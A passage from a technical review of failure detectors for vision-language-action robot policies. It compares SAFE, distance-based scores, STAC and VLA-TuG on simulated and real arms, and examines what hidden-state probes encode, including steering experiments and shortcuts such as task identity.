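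There are several ways to measure the distance to a set. The nearest-neighbour versions average the distance to the closest one, five or ten stored states. They use either straight-line distance or cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors. The Mahalanobis distance summarizes each set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together:

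$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)}.$$

A deviation then counts for more in a direction in which the stored states vary little.

The distance scores use the same labelled failures as SAFE, and they too treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure. Gu and colleagues also let them add up their scores over time, as SAFE-MLP does, whenever this helped on the seen tasks. The comparison with SAFE-MLP therefore comes close to isolating what training a network adds. These are the ROC-AUC values in percent, with seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it:

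| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 72.7 / 73.5 | 90.1 / 80.4 | 73.5 / 73.3 | 89.5 / 84.8 | 81.4 / 78.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 70.2 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 84.5 | 77.0 / 71.1 | 88.9 / 80.1 | 82.3 / 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 67.1 / 69.5 | 92.1 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 70.3 | 90.2 / 71.3 | 81.3 / 73.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.0 / 58.9 | 93.6 / 83.8 | 77.1 / 74.3 | 88.4 / 52.8 | 80.3 / 67.4 |
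| Gripper variation, ten samples | 61.8 / 64.5 | 76.8 / 74.4 | 77.2 / 75.2 | 69.2 / 69.3 | 71.3 / 70.8 |
| STAC, ten samples | – | 83.1 / 85.3 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 60.7 / 62.2 | 63.5 / 65.1 |

On seen tasks, SAFE-MLP averages 81.4% and the cosine score 81.3%, so the trained network adds almost nothing. In these simulations, an engineer who only needs to monitor tasks with recorded failures could do about as well by looking up similar hidden states, although the lookup becomes slow when many states are stored.

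On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP leads the cosine score, the best competitor on average, by 4.1 points. Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE-MLP is 13.5 points ahead. On LIBERO-10, it is 4.0 points ahead with OpenVLA, 3.0 ahead with π0 and 4.2 behind with π0-FAST, an average lead of less than one point.

SAFE looks less favorable when compared with the best competitor in each setting. With π0-FAST, STAC beats both versions of SAFE on unseen tasks. With π0, a detector that measures variation in the gripper command across ten sampled action chunks beats SAFE-MLP by about two points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SAFE, because luck partly determines which of 17 detectors scores best in a noisy test. But SAFE clearly has no advantage on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with these two policies.

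The large gain on SimplerEnv is also uncertain because there are only three splits, each with one held-out task per robot. The standard deviation across splits is 8 points for SAFE-MLP and 12 for the cosine score. If Gu and colleagues used the same splits for every detector, the difference between detectors may vary less than these figures imply, but they report only each detector's standard deviation. When they turned the scores into alarms with SAFE's time-varying threshold, SAFE again had the best combination of accuracy and speed with OpenVLA and on SimplerEnv, and was about level with the best competitor in the other two settings.

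A distance score depends heavily on the choice of distance. The Mahalanobis score drops from 88% on SimplerEnv's seen tasks to 53% on its unseen ones, close to guessing, and straight-line nearest neighbours reach only 55% on OpenVLA's unseen tasks. Both versions of SAFE score at least 71% on unseen tasks in every simulated setting. A network can learn which directions in the hidden states matter for failure, whereas a fixed distance also responds to differences unrelated to failure.

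### Scores computed from the actions

STAC compares the unexecuted part of an action chunk with the new chunk that replaces it, on the assumption that a policy that keeps changing its plan is probably failing. It has the highest ROC-AUC of any method on π0-FAST's unseen tasks, but ranks π0's rollouts slightly worse than chance.

The way each model typically fails may partly explain the consistency score's success with π0-FAST. Gu and colleagues observed that when π0-FAST fails on LIBERO-10, its actions usually become unstable and the arm ends up in odd positions outside the camera's view. OpenVLA more often freezes or trembles in place. A consistency score should catch unstable actions easily, but a frozen robot may keep producing the same plan, which would look consistent.

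*VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports a similar split between two scores that take little compute, ACC and LLMD. ACC works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. LLMD tends to catch more failures when the policy keeps retrying the same action or falls back on default actions that don't fit the scene. Each does well on some tasks, but only their combination is reliable across tasks, and it often matches or beats detectors that need much more compute. The best single score for one policy can therefore work poorly for another that fails differently.

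### The real arm

On the Franka arm, SAFE-MLP does better than every competitor on both seen and unseen tasks, but all the detectors do much worse on unseen tasks. These are the ROC-AUC values in percent, with standard deviations over the five splits:

| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 86.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 5.9 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 77.3 ± 5.8 | 58.7 ± 4.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line | 80.4 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 4.8 |
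| Mahalanobis | 75.5 ± 4.1 | 53.9 ± 5.1 |
| LogpZO | 64.4 ± 7.8 | 52.2 ± 3.7 |
| STAC with a single sample | 45.2 ± 3.7 | 38.0 ± 9.8 |

SAFE-MLP loses 23 points between seen and unseen tasks in the real world, compared with 3 in simulation. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on the more varied real tasks have less in common. The 78% average for unseen tasks covers only the simulated settings, so it overstates how well the probe would do on a new task in a real kitchen.

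If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm with a ROC-AUC of 64% that goes off falsely in 20% of successful rollouts would catch about 37% of failures, counting detections at any point in the rollout. An alarm set off at random in 20% of rollouts would catch 20% of failures. The 37% rate is better, but still too low for an operator to rely on the alarm to protect the robot or its surroundings.

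On the real arm, SAFE-MLP leads nearest neighbours by 6 points on seen tasks, whereas in simulation it was level with the best distance score. Its 4-point lead on unseen tasks is smaller than the variation between splits, and SAFE-LSTM is behind nearest neighbours on both seen and unseen tasks. The single-sample STAC score gives successes higher failure scores than failures more often than not, so a sign that a policy is struggling in simulation can mean little or even the opposite on another robot.

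The conference slides for *SAFE* list a second real-world test, OpenVLA on a WidowX arm. Gu and colleagues have released the rollouts from both arms, so other teams can rerun the detectors without collecting new failures.

In one Franka arm example, SAFE-MLP raises the alarm after the policy has frozen, and in another, after an object has slipped out of the gripper. ROC-AUC counts both as correct detections, but neither alarm would have helped prevent the mistake.

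### Counting only early alarms

Podolinsky and colleagues retested SAFE with two newer policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, and counted an alarm only if it came at or before the failure onset. They used tests that differ increasingly from the training data:

| Test | Policy | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, half the rollouts with an obstructed camera view | π0.5 and GR00T | 7 | 3 |
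| LIBERO-X, new tasks | GR00T | 175 | 43 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | GR00T | 162 | 56 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | GR00T | 159–209 | 9–59 |
| Real arm | GR00T | 7 | 1 |

In the new-task test, the probe may have trained on other tasks that need the same skill and have the same structure. In the new-combination test, elements such as the skill, the kind of object and its relation to a landmark are each familiar, but the combination is new. The new-skill test leaves all tasks that require one of eight skills out of training, so the probe might have to detect failures at stacking without having trained on a stacking task.

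The real-robot test used a Kinova arm on eight tabletop tasks, such as flipping a basket upright. Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 510 demonstrations covering all eight tasks, then trained the probe with each task held out in turn, using five random seeds per task. The policy had therefore trained on the held-out task too, unlike in SAFE's test on the Franka. GR00T still failed in 254 of 399 rollouts.

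Their measure, the area under the early-detection curve, is the average early detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%:

$$A = \frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(x)\,dx,$$

where $x$ is the false-positive rate and $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ the early detection rate. They leave out higher false-positive rates because an alarm that goes off in more than 40% of successful rollouts is impractical. On a diagonal curve, where the early detection rate always equals the false-positive rate, the average is 20%. A detector can score lower than this simply because its alarms come too late.

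The results, in percent, again have seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it:

| Test | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 74.1 / 39.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 | 75.1 / 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 74.1 / 51.2 | 62.9 / 39.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 | 70.5 / 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 64.6 / 40.4 | 59.3 / 42.3 | 69.6 / 30.6 | 67.9 / 40.2 |
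| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.7 / 41.2 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 | 67.0 / 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 62.5 / 30.1 | 56.8 / 23.5 | 71.2 / 15.9 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| Real arm | 44.5 / 25.1 | 40.1 / 20.2 | 43.0 / 19.6 | 47.6 / 25.8 |

On seen tasks, the Mahalanobis score, which requires no network training, beats VLA-TuG in four of the six tests. On unseen tasks it falls steeply, with the largest drop on new skills, from 71% to 16%. VLA-TuG also falls on new skills, but only to 39%. Averaged over the six tests, the Mahalanobis score drops from 67% to 26%, SAFE-LSTM from 64% to 37% and VLA-TuG from 66% to 41%.

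These results are stronger evidence than SAFE's own experiments that training a network helps on unseen tasks. SAFE-LSTM and the Mahalanobis score use the same hidden states and trajectory-level labels here, and SAFE-LSTM does better on unseen tasks in five of the six tests. Some of its advantage could come from its memory, but SAFE-MLP, which keeps only a running total, also beats the Mahalanobis score on unseen tasks in every test except LIBERO-10 with π0.5, where they are level.

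On the real arm's unseen tasks, none of these detectors is much better than chance. On average, VLA-TuG catches 26% of the failures in time and SAFE-LSTM 25%, with false alarms in a fifth of the successes. The standard deviations over the 40 splits are 12 and 19 points. SAFE-LSTM came out slightly ahead when Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure onset one second later, so the ranking of the two is not meaningful.

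### How large VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE is

Podolinsky and colleagues write that VLA-TuG improves on the strongest learned baseline by up to 30%. This is a relative gain on new skills, where VLA-TuG scores 39.0 and the baseline 30.1, a difference of 8.9 points. That baseline, SAFE-LSTM, is the stronger version of SAFE on average but not in every test. On new combinations, VLA-TuG leads SAFE-LSTM by 5.8 points but SAFE-MLP by only 0.8. On new tasks, it trails SAFE-MLP by 2.1 points.

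The lead on new skills is the most convincing because each of the eight runs tests a different skill. The standard deviations are 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM, so the difference is a little over twice its standard error if we treat the runs as independent. They aren't quite independent because their training sets overlap.

The standard deviations understate the uncertainty in the results on new combinations. VLA-TuG's is only 0.6 points, but all three runs use the same unseen rollouts and differ only in how the seen rollouts are divided and in the network's initial weights. A different choice of held-out combinations could easily change the result by more than that.

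The LIBERO-10 figures for seen tasks come from very few failures. π0.5 failed in 110 of its 500 rollouts, and each test set contains 10% of the rollouts from seven tasks, which is 35 rollouts with about eight failures. The Mahalanobis score's 86% on these tasks is therefore weak evidence on its own, but its 71% on LIBERO-X is based on around a hundred failures per run.

The detectors also use different threshold rules. VLA-TuG uses a constant threshold, while SAFE and the distance scores use the time-varying band. Podolinsky and colleagues draw each detector's curve by varying the false-positive target of its own rule. The rule can matter more than the choice of probe. On the unseen tasks of LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's scores gave 51% early detection at a false-positive rate of 26% with the constant threshold, but only 47% at 31% with the band. SAFE might also gain from a constant threshold, or it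 might lose, because its labels encourage scores that rise over time and a band can follow such a rise. Without testing SAFE with a constant threshold, one can't tell how much of VLA-TuG's lead comes from its threshold.

Reimplementing the competing methods introduces another uncertainty, because a team usually gets better results from its own method, which it knows well, than from someone else's. Podolinsky and colleagues tuned the competitors carefully, trying 12 configurations for each version of SAFE and 26 for the distance scores, and never used the unseen tasks to choose among them. But they gave SAFE their own pooled hidden states instead of those from the policy's last layer, and they had to rebuild FailureSpot from its description because its code is not public.

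### Why the two sets of numbers don't compare

On unseen real tasks, SAFE-MLP scores a ROC-AUC of 64% in Gu and colleagues' test and an early-detection area of 20% in Podolinsky and colleagues' test. Most of this difference comes from the scales, since guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 50% but an early-detection area of at most about 20%. If the probe's scores had bell-shaped distributions and every alarm came in time, a ROC-AUC of 64% would correspond to an early-detection area of about 35%.

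Late alarms could explain any remaining gap, because ROC-AUC doesn't measure timing. But the policies, robots, tasks and inputs also differ, so one can't attribute the gap to timing alone or conclude from the two figures that SAFE works better on a Franka than on a Kinova.

Timing seems to explain why detectors that monitor actions do badly in the retest. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, STAC scores between 22% and 29%, and ActProbe, a small LSTM that takes two action signals and the instruction as input, scores between 14% and 23%. STAC's large gain when the onset moves later suggests that many of its alarms come just after the mistake. A robot's movements may look normal until it drops the pot, so a detector based on them has little evidence of a failure beforehand. Hidden states could allow an earlier warning because they also reflect the camera images and the instruction.

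## What the hidden states encode about failure

A high ROC-AUC shows that the hidden states contain information correlated with failure, but not what that information represents. There are at least four candidates: a mistake the robot has already made, a precursor of a mistake, the difficulty of the scene, and how far the robot has got with the task.

| What the hidden state encodes | How the score would behave | What would single it out |
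|---|---|---|
| A mistake already made | It jumps at the failure onset | A jump that successful rollouts do not show at the same stage of the task |
| A precursor | It rises shortly before the onset | A difference, before the onset, between failures and successes from the same starting position |
| Difficulty of the scene | It is high from the first call, even in rollouts that succeed | No difference between failures and successes from the same starting position |
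| Progress through the task | It changes steadily in every rollout | No difference between failures and successes at the same stage |

Comparing rollouts from the same starting position holds the difficulty constant. This is possible with policies such as π0, which generate action chunks from random noise, so the same starting position can lead to success or failure. Progress is harder to hold constant because a lack of it can be a sign of failure. A robot still hovering over a pot when other rollouts have finished is probably failing.

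A simulator would allow a sharper test of whether the probe detects mistakes. The experimenter could remove the pot from the gripper at a chosen moment in a rollout that is going well and check whether its score jumps. The task, the scene and the elapsed time would be almost the same just before and after the removal, so only the lost pot could explain a jump.

### SAFE's failure zone

*SAFE* (Gu et al.) begins its case for the claim that VLAs have general knowledge of their own failures with a t-SNE plot (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) of π0-FAST's hidden states on LIBERO-10. Hidden states from failing rollouts gather in one region, the "failure zone", even when they come from different tasks. The hidden states of one failing rollout enter the zone when the robot drops a pot, while those of a successful rollout never enter it.

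t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For each pair of hidden states $e_i$ and $e_j$, it computes a weight $p_{ij}$ that is large if they are close. It computes a similar weight $q_{ij}$ from their positions $r_i$ and $r_j$ on the plane, and then moves the positions to make the two sets of weights agree:

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|e_i-e_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big), \qquad q_{ij} \propto \frac{1}{1+\|r_i-r_j\|^2}, \qquad C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

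Here $p_{ij}$ is the average of $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, rescaled so that all pairs sum to 1, and $C$ is the loss that t-SNE minimises. Each term of the loss is multiplied by $p_{ij}$, so separating two close neighbours raises $C$ a lot, while getting a large distance wrong raises it very little. The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to each point so that all points have about the same number of neighbours.

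The plot is therefore decent evidence that hidden states from failures in different tasks lie close together. As Gu and colleagues point out, the algorithm had no access to the labels, so it can't have used them to group the points. But the size of the zone and its distance from the other points mean little, and both can change with the settings. The plot also can't show why the hidden states lie close together.

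The failure zone in π0-FAST may have a mundane explanation. When the model fails, the robot's arm usually ends up outside the camera's view, so the images look alike whatever the task was. Hidden states that encoded only the arm's absence would form the same zone. They would still encode a mistake already made, but a robot that neatly put the wrong object in the basket would stay outside the zone.

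Elapsed time is another possible explanation. In the plot, failed rollouts change from blue to red over time, so the red region consists of late steps. Successful LIBERO rollouts end early, and Gu and colleagues do not mention cutting rollouts to equal length for the plot, so few or no successes can appear at those steps. The dropped pot is better evidence because the hidden state moves to a different region in the middle of the rollout, when something visibly goes wrong, but it is only one selected example.

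Not every VLA has a single zone of hidden states where failures gather. π0 has one on LIBERO-10, but OpenVLA's failures form many small, scattered clusters, probably because a robot that has stopped moving produces almost the same hidden state at every step. In the plot for π0-FAST on the real Franka arm, failures and successes are not clearly separated. SAFE-MLP nevertheless reaches about 73% ROC-AUC on unseen tasks with both OpenVLA and π0, so a visible zone is a poor guide to how well a probe will work. A direction in the hidden states can carry information about failure even if larger differences, such as those between tasks, determine which points are close together.

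The trained probe's early alarms also don't match the plot. The dropped-pot rollout started outside the plot's failure zone, as one would expect if the zone reflected mistakes. But with π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP flags 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the threshold is set for 15% false alarms. At that point the robot has hardly moved, so the hidden state can contain little more than the scene, the instruction and the arm's starting position. The early alarms must depend on something other than mistakes, most likely the difficulty of the task or scene.

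### A linear probe on the steps before a failure

Mahato and Ren looked for a signal tied to a particular moment. They ran OpenVLA, with its weights frozen, on five LIBERO-10 tasks and altered only the camera image. Each condition had 100 rollouts, 20 per task. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

At each step, one vector was recorded from inside each of layers 8, 10 and 16 of OpenVLA's 32 transformer layers, while the model generated that step's last action token. Automatic rules set the failure time at the first wrong-object grasp, drop or stall, or at the end of the rollout if none of these occurred. A step counted as positive if it came at most 15 steps before the failure time.

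They compared three scores:

- The mean direction is the difference between the average activation of failed rollouts and that of successful ones. A step's score is its position along this direction.
- The logistic probe is a logistic regression that they trained to separate steps shortly before a failure from much earlier steps and from successful rollouts.
- Action disagreement is the variation in OpenVLA's actions when the image shifts slightly. It uses no activations.

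Within the failed rollouts with the black rectangle, the results were:

| Score | Measure | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean direction | ROC-AUC | 66.6% | 58.5% | 65.4% |
| Mean direction | Average precision | 6.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Logistic probe | ROC-AUC | 95.2% | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Logistic probe | Average precision | 22.9% | 9.2% | 35.2% |

Action disagreement got a ROC-AUC of 49.6%, which is guessing.

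Precision is the share of flagged steps that are positive, and average precision averages it over all thresholds. Average precision is low here because each failed rollout has at most 16 positive steps among several hundred, so random scores would probably get only 3 or 4%. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps are positive. A threshold that catches 26 of them and also flags 5% of the other 970 produces about 49 false warnings, so only 35% of its warnings are right. A probe can therefore have a ROC-AUC of 97% and an average precision of 35%, and the average precision is closer to what an operator would experience.

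Comparing moments within failed rollouts largely rules out scene difficulty as an explanation, because difficulty is the same at every step of a rollout. The probe could still be detecting mistakes, precursors of failure or the robot's progress, and the labels make these hard to tell apart. The rules record a stall when the robot's distance to its target has shrunk by less than a small threshold over 25 steps. All 16 steps labeled positive for a stall therefore fall within it, so the probe is learning to recognize trouble that has already begun.

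The recorded failures also seem to come late in the rollout. In extra runs where a warning changed the robot's action without ending the rollout, the warnings came between 164 and 444 steps before the recorded failure, depending on the version. Those failures must therefore have happened at least that far into the rollout, and many may be timeouts. If so, the positive steps are mostly the last ones, and a probe that tracked elapsed time or progress would also rank them well.

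The limitation Mahato and Ren stress most is that the training and test runs share tasks, starting states and random seed. The image alterations also depend only on the seed, task, rollout number and time step, so a test rollout can be nearly a copy of a training rollout. The probe could memorise much of what it needs, because it has more than 4,096 weights and the 83 failures supply at most 1,743 positive training steps, many of them almost identical. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that a linear probe can separate these steps in hindsight, not that it predicts failures in new rollouts.

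Mahato and Ren also applied the layer-16 scores, without refitting, to failed rollouts in which the image was shifted sideways or up and down (camera jitter). This gives some idea of how much of the result is specific to the training condition. The logistic probe fell from 97.2% to 68.9%, while the mean direction fell only from 65.4% to 63.5%. The logistic probe's large advantage mostly disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from memorised rollouts or from the black rectangle. The probe still did better than guessing, so it isn't just detecting black rectangles. As Mahato and Ren acknowledge, it could be responding to poor images in general or to progress through the task. The jitter rollouts also share their tasks, starting states and seed with the training rollouts.

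A third alteration, changing the colors, produced no failures in 100 rollouts, so it couldn't be used to test the probe. The lack of failures is odd, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images, and it may indicate a problem in the runs or the records.

The probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout with unaltered images. Mahato and Ren treat this as evidence that a probe can rank well and still raise many warnings. They are right about that in general, but the number mostly reflects their threshold. They set it at the 95th percentile of the scores from the same rollouts, so 5% of the steps exceed it however good the probe is. Some of the warnings may also be correct, since rollouts with unaltered images can still fail.

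### Predicting the type of failure

If a probe can tell a missed grasp from a wrong destination, the hidden states must contain information about the type of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG to predict ten types of failure, including a wrong object, a failed grasp, a bad placement and being stuck. For evaluation, they merged the rarest types until each class held at least 5% of the failures, which left seven classes on LIBERO-X and five on the real arm.

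They report balanced accuracy, the average over classes of the share predicted correctly, so that common types don't dominate. Always naming the most common type then gives 14.3% with seven classes and 20% with five, the same as random guessing. The prediction uses the 2.4 seconds up to either the first alarm or the true failure onset. A working monitor would not know the true onset, so Podolinsky and colleagues treat those results as an upper bound. The results, in percent, have seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it:

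| Test | At the first alarm | At the true onset | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 34.2 / 25.5 | 41.3 / 31.0 | 14.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 35.6 / 22.6 | 41.0 / 30.2 | 14.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 33.6 / 20.3 | 42.4 / 30.0 | 14.3 |
| Real arm | 54.3 / 21.7 | 68.4 / 12.1 | 20.0 |

On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the probe is clearly better than the baseline but still predicts the wrong failure type most of the time. With three guesses, its accuracy at the first alarm rises to between 56% and 60%, compared with 43% for three random guesses. The abstract's gain of up to 44% for three guesses is a relative gain on new skills over always guessing the three most common training types, which is only 39% accurate. The gain over random guessing is 31%.

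The task limits how a robot can fail, which weakens these results as evidence about failure. For example, a robot can fail to press a button only in a task that has one. On seen tasks, the probe could learn which failure each task usually produces, and on unseen tasks it could use the instruction to rule out some types. A baseline that predicted the failure type from the instruction alone would show how much this matters, but Podolinsky and colleagues compare the probe only with guessing and with predicting the most common types.

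On the real arm, the probe reaches 68% at the onset on seen tasks but 12% on unseen ones, which is worse than guessing. It had only seven training tasks, so it may have learned little more than which task goes with which failure.

In the simulated tests, accuracy is 5 to 10 points higher at the true onset than at the first alarm. The instruction stays the same throughout a rollout, so a real gain over time would have to come from something that develops as the robot acts, which would fit a precursor or a mistake in progress. But rollouts without an alarm count only in the true-onset results, so part of the difference may come from which failures each set of results includes.

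### Decodable does not mean used

Even a probe that passed all these tests would show only that the hidden states contain information about failure, not that the VLA uses it. For example, an image of a pot on the floor produces different activations from an image of a pot in the gripper, and a probe can learn that difference whether or not it affects the robot's next action.

In two of Gu and colleagues' examples, OpenVLA and π0 each miss a grasp and carry on to the placing movement as if they were holding the object, and SAFE-LSTM's score crosses the threshold. The hidden states contain enough information to trigger the alarm, but the policy doesn't go back for the object. The examples don't show whether the probe detected the empty gripper or the inappropriate movement that followed.

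Changing the information about failure in the hidden states can prevent failures only if the policy uses that information.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. As a remedy, Mahato and Ren cite the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 for research on language. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and train a probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so any success shows how much the probe can memorise. The probe's result on the real task is convincing only if it is much better than its result on the control task.

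A control for Mahato and Ren's experiment would pick a random step in each failed training rollout, label it as the point of failure, and label the matching step of the test rollout the same way. If the layer-16 probe still reached a ROC-AUC near 97%, that figure would be almost no evidence that the hidden states encode failure. Using new starting states would remove the problem more directly.

Mahato and Ren recommend comparing the probe with one that uses only the observations, to test whether the VLA's activations add anything to what is already visible in the images. Their probe beats action disagreement, but that doesn't settle the question, because action disagreement is a weak baseline that ignores most of the image. Zhu and colleagues make a related comparison between hidden states and features of the robot's actions.

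To find out whether the policy uses the information, one has to change it and see what happens. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing, from 2021, removes the information. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe has learned, then

$$e' = e - \frac{w^{\top}e}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

is the hidden state without its component along $w$. Other directions may carry the same information, so one trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the step until no linear probe works. If the policy then behaves just as before, it wasn't using that information, at least not in a form that a linear probe can find.

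### Changing the hidden states of a VLA

The alternative to removing a direction is to add to it, which researchers call steering. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine a probe with a rule for steering. Their observer is a linear probe $\hat\xi = W^{\top}x + b$ on the average of all token vectors at one layer. If the observer's output is above the allowed maximum $\xi_{\max}$, their controller adds

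$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

to every token, which is the smallest change that brings the output down to the limit. Suppose $W = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (1, 1)$, so the output is 7. With a limit of 2, the change is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new average is (0.4, 0.2), and the output is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

Buurmeijer and colleagues found linear directions for properties of the robot's state and actions in OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. State was generally easier to recover than action. Steering along these directions changed the models' outputs. Steering π0.5 in LIBERO and on a real arm kept the robot within set limits more often, preserved its performance on the task, and added about 1% to running time. This is good evidence that VLAs can use linearly encoded information, though the information studied here is about movements and states rather than failure.

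Swann and colleagues' study, also from March 2026, learns its features from the data. According to Buurmeijer and colleagues, it trains sparse autoencoders on π0.5's activations and tests the resulting features by adding and removing them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) covers five VLAs with more than 520 autoencoders. Its dictionaries have four or eight times as many features as the vector has numbers, and only 64 features are active for any token. Neither of the March studies causally tests a failure direction, and Podolinsky and colleagues write that neither directly establishes a failure alarm. They list Swann and colleagues' method among those in which a person specifies when to steer.

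Sparse features could help separate the four candidates. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes each feature by statistics such as the share of episodes in which it appears, how often it switches on and how long it stays on. A feature for a difficult scene should be on from the start, while one for a dropped object should switch on once, partway through. A feature for an ordinary stage of the task would also switch on partway through, so telling it apart from a feature for a dropped object would require comparing failures with successes.

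Two other papers apply sparse features directly to failures. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores features by how strongly they are associated with clean successes or with "state hallucination" failures. The name suggests that in these failures the policy acts on a state of the scene that isn't real, perhaps by trying to place an object it never picked up. Some features are selectively associated with these failures, and according to the title, unlearning reduces the hallucination. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests whether the model uses a feature by fixing that feature at a large value while the model runs, a form of steering.

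Searching a dictionary of features for those related to failure is the right kind of experiment, but it needs careful controls. A dictionary for a vector of 2,048 numbers has at least 8,192 features. If each had a 1% chance of looking related to failure by accident, about 80 would. Researchers therefore need to find the features on some tasks and test them on others.

Lower success after steering is also weak evidence on its own, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a policy. Mahato and Ren set a suitable standard, requiring that a direction found on training tasks change both actions and outcomes on held-out tasks as predicted, and that random directions of the same size not do so. A lower failure score after steering isn't evidence either, because Buurmeijer and colleagues' formula guarantees the observer's new output whatever the robot then does.

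Stronger evidence would be a change in behavior that only makes sense if the policy uses the information. If a direction encodes a missed grasp, adding it to the hidden state while the robot is holding the pot should make the robot reach for the pot again. Removing it after a real miss should make the robot carry on with an empty gripper. If neither happens, the direction may still be useful for an alarm, but the policy is probably not using it to recover.

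Park and colleagues got better results by executing the action chunk with the lowest failure score, which shows that the score is useful for choosing actions. It doesn't show that π0 itself uses the information behind the score, because they changed which action the robot carried out and left the hidden states alone.

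## Shortcuts: task identity, elapsed time and changes of scene

A probe can rank failed rollouts above successful ones without detecting failure, by relying on some other property that is more common among the failed ones. That property can be the robot's task, because some tasks are harder than others. It can also be the length of the rollout or a change of scene, such as a moved camera. A VLA's hidden states can contain information about all three, because they reflect the instruction, the images and what the robot has done so far.

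### Recognising the task

Suppose a robot attempts two tasks 100 times each, failing 80 times at task A and 20 times at task B. A probe that can only tell the tasks apart gives every rollout of task A a score of 1 and every rollout of task B a score of 0. The 100 failures and 100 successes form 10,000 pairs:

| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | the failure |
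| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tie |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | the success |

A tie counts as half a win, so the ROC-AUC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 80%. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the ROC-AUC is 50%.

An operator could get the same alarms as this probe's from a list of past success rates, and they would not show when to step in. The probe would still look excellent as an alarm. It would go off at the first call of every task A rollout, catching 80% of the failures before anything had gone wrong, with false alarms in 20% of the successes. Its area under the early-detection curve would be 61%, while VLA-TuG averages 41% on unseen tasks.

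In general, the pooled ROC-AUC is a weighted average over two kinds of pair:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different tasks}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs in which the failure and the success come from the same task. With $K$ equally common tasks, $w$ is at most $1/K$. On the seven seen tasks of LIBERO-10, therefore, at least six pairs in seven compare a failure at one task with a success at another. Differences in difficulty between tasks can affect all of those pairs.

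The real-arm data of Gu and colleagues rule out this shortcut, because every task has 30 successes and 30 failures. A probe that only recognised the task would get an ROC-AUC of exactly 50%, so SAFE-MLP's 87% on seen tasks must come from something else. With balanced data, differences in scores between tasks can lower the pooled ROC-AUC. If failures score 0.9 and successes 0.7 on one task, and 0.5 and 0.3 on another, the probe is perfect within each task, but the pooled ROC-AUC is only 75% because the second task's failures score lower than the first task's successes. SAFE-MLP's 64% on unseen real tasks could therefore understate how well it works within each of them. The differences would still be a problem for an operator who uses one threshold for all tasks.

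The simulated data have no such balance. In SimplerEnv, π0's success rates range from 40% to 88%. At those rates, a probe that only recognised the task would get about 69% on the seen tasks, averaged over the possible choices of three tasks per robot. SAFE-MLP gets 90%, so it has clearly learned more than task identity. The failure rates on LIBERO-10 are not evened out either, and the same calculation there would need each task's success rate.

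Holding tasks out of training helps because the probe can't learn their failure rates directly. Its scores may still reflect the failure rates of related tasks, for example by being high whenever the instruction mentions stacking. SimplerEnv avoids this because each robot has only one held-out task and its own ROC-AUC, which therefore compares failed rollouts only with successful rollouts of the same task. SAFE-MLP still reaches 85%. This is the best evidence in the paper's simulations that the probe does more than recognise tasks, although it comes from only three random splits.

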